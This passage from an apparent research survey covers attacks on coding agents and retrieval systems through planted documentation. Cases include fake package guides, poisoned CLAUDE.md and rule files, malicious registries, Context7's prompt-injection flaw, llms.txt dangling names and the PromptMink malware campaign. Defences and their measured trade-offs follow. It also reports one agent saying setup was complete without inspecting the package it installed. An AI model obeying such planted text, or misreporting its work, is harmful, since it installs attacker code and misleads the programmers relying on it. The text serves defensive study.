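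Shmueli suggests that Stripe's larger range of add-ons made an unfamiliar Stripe package more plausible, which may be why Opus warned about it less often. The two guides also differed in structure, so the test can't confirm this explanation.

Shmueli develops LAP, a competitor to Context Hub that accepts no community documents, and discloses this in the article. The prompts are a bigger problem for the results, because the standing instructions told the agent always to consult Context Hub and to follow the setup steps in its documentation. An agent that added the package was therefore doing what it had been told, and one without those instructions might have been less likely to add it.

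However, the prompts were fairly close to how people use the service. In May 2026, two automated security audits, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context-hub* (2026) and Socket's *context-hub* (2026), examined the instruction file for agents using Context Hub. Neither found malware, but both found that the file instructs agents to treat the documentation they fetch as an authority.

The test also skipped the hardest step for an outsider, getting a maintainer to accept the guide. Shmueli found in the project's public record that maintainers often accepted documentation within hours, while three proposed security fixes had received no review. This suggests that a fake guide might have been accepted, but nobody tried submitting one. The packages did not exist, so no malicious code ran, and the experiment measured only whether agents would write the package names into a project.

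### Project files that outlast the session

An unused line in CLAUDE.md may seem less dangerous than a dependency that is ready to install, but it can do harm later because the file remains after the session ends. When the programmer saves the project to a shared repository, colleagues receive the file with everything else, and their agents read it too.

The claim also gains authority when it moves into a project file. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, an agent should trust a project's instruction file more than a web page. A later agent has no reason to connect the claim with the original guide, which may have been deleted by then.

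The tests did not show this spread to other people's machines, though Shmueli describes it as proven. The test script reset the folder after every run, so no second agent ever read an altered CLAUDE.md.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested that second half separately in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, starting with guideline files that were already poisoned. Programmers often download guideline files from public collections because writing detailed ones for each project takes time. The researchers added text to ordinary files so that agents would replace a well-known Python package with one the attacker controls. The attack had high success rates across eight agent frameworks and 13 models, including combinations the researchers had not used to develop it. Detectors built to find prompt injections either missed most of the poisoned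 files or flagged many harmless ones.

Simple handwritten injections were considerably less effective than Wang and colleagues' optimised text, partly because a guideline file is long and the rest of its text dilutes the effect of one planted line. A single sentence about a fake Stripe package might therefore influence later sessions less reliably.

The danger extends beyond packages. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reports a case involving AGENTS.md, a similar guideline file that several companies' agents read.

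### Misspelled names and untrusted registries

Shmueli tested one agent and one kind of fake package. Bagmar and Saraf ran a much broader experiment in June 2026 and released it in July. They built small Python projects with working code and, following twelve scenarios, planted a problem in each project's setup files. They then told an agent that they had just copied the project and wanted it set up and tested, without mentioning security.

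The researchers tested nine combinations of model and harness, using four harnesses: Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. An agent passed only if it avoided the problem or flagged it before installing anything. The researchers scored each run mainly on what the agent had installed, so an agent could not pass by giving a reassuring account of its work. The agents raised no false alarms on projects with nothing wrong, although there were few such projects.

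The table shows how many runs caught the problem in five of the scenarios. One uses an obvious misspelling of a package name, such as "requsts" for "requests", and another uses a plausible alternative spelling, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core". In the other three, the name is normal but the package comes from a registry that the attacker controls. That registry is on the programmer's own computer, on an unfamiliar outside website, or hidden in a long list of requirements that the main instructions don't discuss.

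| Harness and model | Obvious misspelling (of 30) | Alternative spelling (of 30) | Registry on own computer (of 10) | Registry on outside website (of 10) | Registry hidden in list (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
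| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 30 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents caught 268 of 270 obvious misspellings but only 17 of 90 packages from a registry on the programmer's own computer. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that training explains the difference. Training data contains the correct names of popular packages many times over, along with many security notices about misspelled ones. But company software routinely uses extra registries. The researchers found that over 5,500 README files (the introductory pages of software projects) on GitHub include the setting that adds an extra registry, and more than 10,000 dependency lists include the address of PyTorch's legitimate one.

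An agent can catch a misspelled package name by comparing it with names it already knows. It usually can't check a registry's address this way, because it would need to know which registries the company uses, and the only document that mentions them may be the one the attacker edited.

An extra registry is dangerous even when the project has a good reason to use one. Python's standard installer searches every registry it is configured to use and normally installs the highest version it finds. In one scenario, the project needed a private library from a second registry. That registry also offered version 99.0.0 of pytest, a popular testing tool, a number far above any genuine version. An agent that followed the README to get the private library could therefore install the attacker's pytest as well.

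All five combinations that used Claude Code or Copilot CLI avoided installing the fake pytest in every run, while the other four installed it in at least eight runs out of ten. But some agents avoided it by installing the packages in separate steps, which they did to prevent version conflicts and not because they suspected anything. Avoiding the attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognised it.

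The good results on names also have limits. Three combinations never caught the misspelled names, even though the researchers put 377 of them into a single project. Agents may also do worse with names that are new instead of misspelled. Shmueli's fake Stripe package had no well-known original to compare it with, and neither Haiku nor Sonnet resisted it reliably. The attacks by Ye and colleagues likewise worked best with names that sounded like new editions. An attacker who knows this is likely to invent a package and write a convincing guide to it.

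### The same model in a different harness

Opus caught the registry on the programmer's computer in every run with Claude Code, but in only one of ten with Copilot CLI. To check this, Bagmar and Saraf ran the Copilot version 30 more times with exactly the same project. Opus caught the attack in nine. Other comparisons went in the opposite direction:

| Model and attack | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
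|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, registry on own computer | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry on outside website | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry set by a configuration file | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, two kinds of misleading name | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. Any rating of a model's safety at this task therefore needs to specify the harness, and neither of these two harnesses is safer in general.

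Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first row to Claude Code pausing for approval before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. They attribute the second to Copilot CLI's standing instructions, which emphasise security and apparently make the model cautious about unfamiliar websites. An address on the programmer's own computer looks like an ordinary test setup and does not trigger the same caution.

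The explanation for the first row is uncertain. All the runs were automatic, with nobody to approve actions, and changing the harness also changes the model's instructions and tools. The experiment shows that the harness matters, but not which part of it is responsible. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) examines the harness's role more directly by comparing harnesses with their built-in security mechanisms on and off, which earlier studies had seldom done.

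Having to read or write out misleading dependency names apparently helps a model notice them. With Claude Code, Sonnet tended to run the install command exactly as it appeared in the README, while with Copilot CLI it first rewrote the list of dependencies. When the misspelled names were in such a list from the start, every combination of model and harness caught them, in all 270 runs.

When Opus refused to use the registry on the programmer's computer, it had often inspected the package as well as the address. It downloaded the package without installing it and found code that searched for passwords and access keys. In one failed run, Sonnet reported that setup was complete without ever opening the package. Opus's method works well when the malicious code is readable and sits in the package that the document names, but real attackers have started hiding it elsewhere.

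### Warnings that come too late

Agents sometimes flag a bad package only after trying to install it. In the tests with misleading names, agents tried to install the attacker's package in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they corrected or flagged the name afterwards. No harm followed because the names were unregistered, but if an attacker had registered them, the malicious code could have run before the warning appeared.

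Old versions with published security flaws were the one problem that no combination caught before installation. Bagmar and Saraf listed outdated versions of ten popular packages, and the agents installed them in all 270 runs. Opus named the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations never mentioned it. A late warning has some value here, because a flawed package does no harm by itself and the programmer can update it before releasing the program.

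The models could describe these flaws when asked about them directly. Similarly, Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted registry in all ten runs, but identified the package every time when the user then asked for a quick security review. A request to set up a project doesn't seem to prompt the model to apply this knowledge.

In a separate test, the JavaScript package installer npm printed a security notice after it finished. Opus passed the notice on to the user in all 20 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in one of 20.

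Agents were much more careful about instructions from an unexpected place. In another of the twelve scenarios, the program produced an error message with instructions to install a package. All nine combinations refused in every run. The agents noticed that the project's documentation never mentioned the package and that the component it was supposed to supply was already there.

That result may depend on those clues. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, July 2026) reports a demonstration in which Claude Code, while trying to fix an error, ran an attack that researchers had hidden in an internet address record. The project it was working on contained no malicious code.

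Bagmar and Saraf also cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues that compared direct instructions with documentation. Against strong defences, openly malicious instructions never succeeded, but the same harmful code succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts when it was part of documentation that the agent reused. Agents seem to check a request less carefully when it appears where setup instructions normally go.

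Bagmar and Saraf did not test people, so whether people would do better is unknown. They cite a study of about 117,000 dependency changes in real projects, in which AI agents picked a version with a known flaw 2.46% of the time and people 1.64% of the time. The difference is small, and the study covered accidental choices, not planted documents. Several of the harnesses ran with approval prompts turned off. With prompts on, a programmer who reads each command before allowing it could catch some of these attacks. The results are from June 2026 and may not hold for current models with the same names, because companies sometimes update a model without renaming it.

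### The Context7 flaw

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Noma found a serious weakness in Context7, a service that supplies coding agents with documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, programmers had downloaded Context7's software more than 8 million times. The service let a library's maintainers add instructions for AI assistants and delivered them to agents unchanged. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and write these instructions.

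In the researchers' demonstration, an agent that requested documentation for a poisoned library collected passwords and keys from the programmer's files, sent them away and then deleted other files. This was prompt injection, because the added text gave the agent instructions. The instructions came with genuine-looking documentation from a service the programmer had chosen, so the agent could not reliably tell them from the documentation. The researchers also found that an attacker could manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look reputable.

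Noma reported the flaw on 18 February, and Upstash, the company that runs Context7, released a fix on 23 February. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

An official record of the flaw appeared only six months later and could be mistaken for a report of a new incident. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, is dated 18 August and covers Context7 versions up to 2.1.2. The advisory behind the entry, VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, credits a researcher at Noma and describes the same weakness. VulnCheck rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10, whereas Infosecurity Magazine calls it critical.

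### Documentation that points to nothing

Researchers came closer to a real attack in August 2026, when they got AI agents inside companies to run code the researchers had supplied. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which directs AI agents to the site's documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found llms.txt files on 120 domains that referred to names nobody had registered. Anyone could register one of those names and control what an agent would find there.

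Researchers registered a package name that documentation already mentioned. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server in less than an hour.

In this case, the documentation was genuine and only the package was planted. An attacker who finds such a gap doesn't need to write a persuasive guide or get one accepted, because the company has already published one. An agent that checks whether documentation comes from the official website would still install the package. The experiment shows that agents in real companies will run a stranger's code because a document refers to it, but it was a demonstration, and the researchers controlled the server the agents contacted.

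### PromptMink

PromptMink is a real malware campaign. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report for the security company ReversingLabs, traces it to September 2025 and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the attackers targeted cryptocurrency developers with more than 300 versions of 60 packages, published mostly on npm.

The packages came in two layers. The outer ones offered useful-looking functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. They listed many dependencies, nearly all of them popular and genuine, but one was an inner package that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the inner packages on 7 October 2025, the attackers uploaded the same code under a new name that day and pointed an outer package to it, so the outer packages kept whatever reputation they had built up.

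On 28 February 2026, a change to an automated cryptocurrency trading program added one of the outer packages. The project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. A month earlier, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had written that the same package had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency.

Pezo suspects that the attackers were aiming at coding agents. Every package had a README full of boasts about how well it worked, and there were far more packages than a campaign against people would seem to need. An attacker can also test a README on a model repeatedly before publishing it, which isn't possible with human targets. Pezo says only that this evidence "suggests" agents might have been the real targets, but the FAQ at the end of the same report states it as fact.

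The boastful READMEs have other possible explanations. They attract people too, and the attackers evidently used a language model to write much of their material, which could account for the tone and the quantity. One package still contained the model's offer to disguise the README as well. The co-author label also doesn't show whether Claude found and recommended the package or the programmer asked for it by name.

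The damage is also less clear than the headline suggests. Pezo confirms that a published program included the malicious package and says this gave the attackers access to users' wallets, but identifies no one who lost money. The Hacker News (2026) used a report ReversingLabs shared with it to cover the campaign, so its article is not independent confirmation. ReversingLabs also offers tools that screen packages for coding agents.

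Even the most careful agent in Bagmar and Saraf's tests would probably have struggled to catch PromptMink. An agent that opened the outer package, as Opus did with the suspicious one, would have found nothing wrong with its code unless it also followed the list of dependencies to the inner package. From February 2026 the attackers also packed the inner code into compiled programs, which a language model cannot easily read. This increased the size of one version from about 5 kilobytes to 85 megabytes, unusually large for a package described as only checking data.

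## Which defences work, and how well

The most careful agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests stopped an attack by opening a package just before they would have installed it. Other defences can catch a planted document earlier. A website can refuse to publish it, a search engine can rank it low, software can remove it from the results, and a model can give its claims less weight. Most of these defences have a drawback, usually that they discard genuine documents or lose good answers.

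### Before anyone searches

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policy for web search also covers AI answers. The policy now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and it can lower a site's ranking or remove the site from its results. Several of the rules fit planted documents well. They forbid using AI to mass-produce pages that add nothing for readers, buying an expired domain to exploit its ranking, and pretending to offer a company's official customer support, as the fake router manual does.

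Google's policy has gaps. One rule forbids outsiders from publishing on a well-known site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but exempts forums, comment sections and press-release services. A separate rule covers spam that users post on such sites, often without the owner's knowledge. In the European Economic Area, Google does not penalise pages that break the first rule, though it may rank them separately from the rest of the site. The policy applies only to Google's search, so a page that Google removes can still reach a chatbot through another search engine.

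It is unclear whether the clarification has changed anything, because the policy gives no figures on enforcement. In China, state television exposed the trade in fake reviews. Luo and Chen report that the country's internet regulator has started enforcement under a 2026 campaign called Qinglang, but they give no results either.

Stores of software documentation can check who is publishing. For example, a store could accept a guide to Stripe's software only from someone who proves control of Stripe's website or code repository by posting a code there. That would have kept Shmueli's fake Stripe guide out of Context Hub, but it would also keep out guides by volunteers, which are much of the appeal of a shared store. Ownership checks also don't stop a dishonest owner. The PromptMink attackers owned the packages that their READMEs promoted. In the llms.txt demonstration, the documentation came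 from the right companies and still pointed to names that anyone could register. There seem to be no measured success rates for ownership checks, so these few cases are the best available evidence.

Human review of contributed documents is often quick, as at Context Hub, or missing. Bagmar and Saraf note that many projects merge changes to documentation automatically. They describe an attack on Ultralytics, a Python package with 8.9 million downloads a month. Someone used a request labelled as a documentation change to make the project's automated build system release versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Even careful reviewers can't check everything from their desks. They can look up a package name, but to check how long to hold down a router's reset button, they would need the router or its real manual.

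### Filtering what a search finds

Software can screen retrieved documents before the model reads them. Many published filters report near-perfect detection, but Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that these results often depend on how researchers made the planted documents. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the user's question from PoisonedRAG's planted passages and changed nothing else, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions. But the share that got past RAGuard, a published filter they rebuilt, rose from 19% to 76%.

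They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted documents that contained the question word for word. Twelve did not report a false-positive rate (the share of genuine documents that a filter rejects) at the setting the filter would use in practice. A detection rate means little without that number, since a filter that rejected everything would catch every fake.

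A filter typically gives each document a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold, and the threshold can fail even when the scores are good. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that caught all the planted passages in a medical collection. They then padded those passages with shuffled words to match the length of the genuine ones. The filter still tended to score planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones (0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but it missed 98.6% of them because their scores had dropped below the threshold. A new threshold that rejected 5% of genuine documents would have cut the misses to 32.1%, but an operator would have to choose it without knowing how the next attacker will write.

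Removing near-duplicates takes little effort and stops an attacker from winning by repetition when the copies are exact. Schuster and colleagues had tested repetition only with exact copies. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested groups of six planted passages that supported the same false answer in different words. Filters that compare wording caught identical copies but not these. Filters that compare meaning caught more of them, but flagged nine times as many pairs of genuine documents on the same subject. Models that read the reworded passages gave the attacker's answer 22.8% of the time, against 4.0% for identical copies, so paraphrasing apparently doesn't weaken the attack.

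Other detectors look for a passage that matches the question far better than the rest. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested one on HotpotQA questions, with five retrieved passages each. They set it to raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary questions. With one planted passage per question, it stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted, it stopped none of the 96 such answers, because every retrieved passage was planted and none stood out.

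### Changing the order of the pages

Luo and Chen tested four defences on FORGE, with the fake brand on the first three of the ten pages.

| Defence | Models tested | Effect on the fake brand | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put pages from more credible kinds of site first | 6 open | Fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | None removed |
| Keep only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | 12 | Removed in 90% of cases | 52–73%, depending on the model |
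| Keep only brands the model also names without reading any pages | 6 open | Removed in 95% of cases | 62–79%, depending on the model |
| Tell the model to be sceptical | 12 | Fooled rate rose from 43% to 53% | Not measured |

The first defence put news media and brands' own websites at the top, shops next and user-written pages last, to keep them out of the influential first place. Re-ranking helped all six models. It stopped 219 answers from recommending the fake but made 106 others recommend it, so the total fell by only about a sixth. Some of the altered pages were on news or shopping sites, so the new order moved them up.

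Luo and Chen sorted 63 web domains by hand and treated every other site as a shop. Under that rule, a fake manual on a new website would rank above genuine forum posts. A longer list would help, but someone would have to keep it up to date, and a sponsored article on a news site would still rank at the top.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) treats a page's search rank as a sign of its reliability. It looks for a large group of documents that don't contradict one another, favouring those that rank higher. The method has a mathematical guarantee under certain assumptions, but search rank is a doubtful signal for products, since user-written pages often come first. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that also looks for contradictions. It rejected 42% of genuine documents and took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary desktop processor.

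### Letting each page vote

When a model reads ten pages together, one planted page can affect how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question once for each page, seeing only that page, so a planted page can corrupt only one of the ten answers. Software then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, the software picks the most common answer. For other questions, one version of the system counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes a final answer from the frequent keywords alone.

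This makes it possible to prove that some attacks must fail. Let v₁ be the number of genuine pages that support the leading answer, v₂ the number that support the runner-up, and k the number of planted pages. The leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > k

because the attacker can add at most k votes to the runner-up.

In this invented example, a search returns ten pages about a router, three of them planted, and the question is whether the owner should change the factory password:

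| | Well-known router | Obscure router |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pages that say to change it | 5 | 1 |
| Genuine pages that say to keep it | 1 | 0 |
| Genuine pages that don't discuss it | 1 | 6 |
| Planted pages that say to keep it | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Change it, 5 votes to 4 | Keep it, 3 votes to 1 |

For the well-known router, changing the password leads by 5 − 1 = 4 votes among the genuine pages, so the three planted pages cannot overturn the result, whatever they contain. With one fewer correct page, the lead would be three and the vote would be tied.

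The obscure router is in a data void. Seven of its ten pages are genuine, but six of those don't answer the question, so the three planted pages outvote the one that does. A vote may do worse here than an ordinary chatbot, which could detect that the dissenting page comes from the manufacturer or that the planted advice contradicts basic security. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can work only when useful genuine pages outnumber planted ones. Otherwise, they say, even a person relying on the same pages could not find the right answer.

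Researchers tested RobustRAG mostly with one planted page among ten, using models from 2023 such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time without the defence succeeded about 10% of the time with it. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. The main drawback is the extra computing, because the model has to answer once per page.

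Voting did less well in Dahal and Xiong's comparison, published in October 2026. They adapted several defences to the same small model, Llama 3 8B, and gave each the same retrieved passages. Another language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table gives the number of endorsements per 100 questions:

| Question set and planted passages per question | No defence | Keyword voting | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
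|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| HotpotQA, five | 77 | 58 | 76 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, one | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Natural Questions, five | 59 | 47 | 65 | 2 |

With one planted passage, voting halved the number of endorsements on Natural Questions but made almost no difference on HotpotQA. This may be because many HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two documents, which a model can't do if it reads each passage alone. The judge was unsure about 6% to 29% of answers, so small differences in the table mean little.

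TrustRAG had by far the fewest endorsements, but it is hard to establish how much it worsens answers to ordinary questions. When Dahal and Xiong ran it on 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions with no attack, the judge could not tell whether 147 of the answers were right or wrong, compared with 80 without a defence. TrustRAG tends to give long, qualified answers. It had also discarded most genuine documents in one of Jung and colleagues' tests, so its few endorsements may come partly from ignoring documents of every kind.

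Recommendations are harder to settle by vote than facts, because genuine pages rarely agree on the best restaurant or face cream. Luo and Chen's second defence kept a brand only if enough of the ten pages mentioned it. The fake brand was on three pages, so a threshold of three let it through, yet still removed 49% of the genuine recommendations. A threshold of four caught the fake in 90% of cases but removed 63% of the genuine recommendations. A threshold of five removed 74% of them, with almost no further benefit. An attacker who planted a fourth page would defeat the threshold of four.

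### Telling the model to be careful

The simplest defence is an extra sentence in the model's standing instructions. Luo and Chen told models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked the support of several independent sources, and to rank such brands lower or leave them out. With this instruction, the rate at which the six commercial models were fooled rose by an average of 24 percentage points, including from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 48% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate for the open models fell by an average of 3 points. The instruction did the most harm on phones and computers, where models had been hardest to fool.

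Luo and Chen think the warning makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have passed over. The wording may also have helped the fake brand, because it called for support from several sources. The fake was on three pages, while about half of the genuine brands that models recommended were on fewer than three. The fake's three pages were not independent, but a model had no easy way to detect that.

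Some of the increase may come from the scoring, which counted any answer containing the fake's name. A model told to leave out suspicious brands might name one only to explain why it left it out. Luo and Chen checked in their main test that answers naming the fake actually recommended it, but they don't describe doing this for the sceptical prompt.

Searching responses for the attacker's answer can greatly overcount failures. By this method, TrustRAG appeared to have caused 20 new failures on HotpotQA. Dahal and Xiong read all 20 responses and found that 14 mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

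Even so, cautious prompts probably do cause harm. Dahal and Xiong told their judge to separate endorsements from mentions. With one planted passage, a prompt warning about unreliable evidence still raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Their prompt, model and questions all differed from Luo and Chen's. A general warning doesn't help a model work out which page is wrong.

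### Training away the effect of repetition

Instructions to ignore repetition had only partly helped, so Schuster and colleagues trained a model to resist it. They started with two copies of Gemma 3 4B and left one unchanged as the teacher. They trained the other, the student, to give the same answer probabilities for a pair of conflicting tables whether or not one of the tables appeared twice.

Training reduced the following quantity, where T and S are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ:

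L = 0.2 × D(T without repetition, S without repetition) + 0.8 × D(T without repetition, S with repetition)

The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second, which is weighted four times as heavily, penalises the student when a repeated table changes the student's answer.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on government agencies and social media accounts, which it had not seen in training, and added an instruction to consider credibility. Repeating a table with no source moved the original model's preference by 45.9 points against a government table and the student's by 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. When the repeated table came from a social media account, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

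However, the training also weakened the model's preference for named sources. Without repetition, the original model favoured a government table over one with no source by 29.6 points, while the trained model favoured it by 21.5 points, or 72.5% of the original preference. The model's small preference for government over social media grew from 3.4 points to 9.1.

These results come from one small model reading tables about fictional subjects, and Schuster and colleagues did not test their training on ordinary web pages. Such a method would be useful there, because the alternative of deleting every repeated claim would also delete independent confirmation. But it does not protect against a single planted page with a government agency's name at the top.

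### Checking the finished answer

One defence checks a model's answers against a store of knowledge that the attacker cannot edit. Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph of medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and looks for each relationship in the graph. If a relationship is missing, the software flags the answer as possible misinformation.

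The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught (R) with the share of flags that were correct (P), was 85.7%:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. This is a much better trade-off than most web page filters offer, and the check works regardless of how the false claim reached the model. A check against a graph that lacks bixonimania would flag an answer that described the disease as real, but it would also flag a genuine new disease until somebody added it to the graph.

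Medicine suits this method because experts already maintain large databases of established relationships. Luo and Chen's third defence had no such database and relied on the model's own prior knowledge instead. It kept a recommended brand only if the same model had also listed it when asked for five brands with no pages to read. That removed almost every fake, but also 68% of the genuine recommendations on average. The filter removes brands outside the model's prior knowledge, and people search the web largely to find things of that kind.

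After a wrong answer, operators can also try to find the document responsible and delete it, a stage Tran and colleagues call traceback. A simple method is to remove documents and ask the question again. In one of Dahal and Xiong's tests, with five planted passages per question, 90 answers changed to include the attacker's claim, and removing the planted passages got rid of the claim in 87 of them. The researchers already knew which passages to remove, whereas an operator would have to try different combinations. Deleting one planted passage may not be enough, because another copy may have the same effect. In 91 of 92 successful attacks in that test, at least one planted passage could produce the false answer by itself.

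### Checks before an agent installs anything

Coding agents install software from documents they have no good way to judge, but a program can easily look up some of the relevant facts. Bagmar and Saraf first tried instructions, giving three OpenAI models in the Codex harness security prompts at three levels of detail. All the prompts told the agents to examine where packages came from. Without a security prompt, the agents never caught an untrusted registry hidden in a list of dependencies. With increasingly specific prompts, they caught it in 33%, 87% and 93% of runs.

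The same prompts had no effect on an outdated package with a published security flaw, which the agents installed every time. In one run, the agent noted that the version was quite old and installed it anyway. In a separate test, Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known flaws, and it caught the problem in all ten runs, up from two. These instructions worked far better than the general warnings about unreliable pages, probably because they named something specific to check, but whoever writes them has to foresee the attack.

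A fixed check doesn't depend on the model noticing anything. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines for Claude Code that intercepts every command to Python's installer, pip, before it runs. The program checks:

- whether the package exists, how new it is, and whether its name is suspiciously close to that of another package
- whether the command, a list of dependencies or a configuration file points to an untrusted registry
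- whether a public database lists a security flaw in the requested version

If any check fails, the program blocks the command. It caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios it was built for, including the outdated versions that every agent had installed in every run. It missed the attack that used an error message to get the agent to install a package, because that package exists on the official registry and has nothing obviously wrong with it. The agents had refused to install it every time, so the program and the model each stop some attacks that the other misses.

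False alarms seem rare so far. The checks on names and sources flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, each because its name is one letter away from another's, as with tomli and toml. Popular packages are an easy test, though. Many companies run their own registries, and the program would block those until someone approved them. Bagmar and Saraf suggest letting agents install freely from registries the company has already configured, and requiring a person's confirmation for any other.

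Bagmar and Saraf describe the program as a demonstration and tested it only on attacks they had designed it to catch. It reads the text of pip commands, so it misses other ways of installing packages, and an attacker who controls the README could tell the agent to use one of those. They recommend that a finished version check every package an installation would bring in. That would make it more useful against campaigns like PromptMink, which hid malicious code in dependencies. Checking the age of every package might have caught the replacements the attackers uploaded after npm removed earlier packages.
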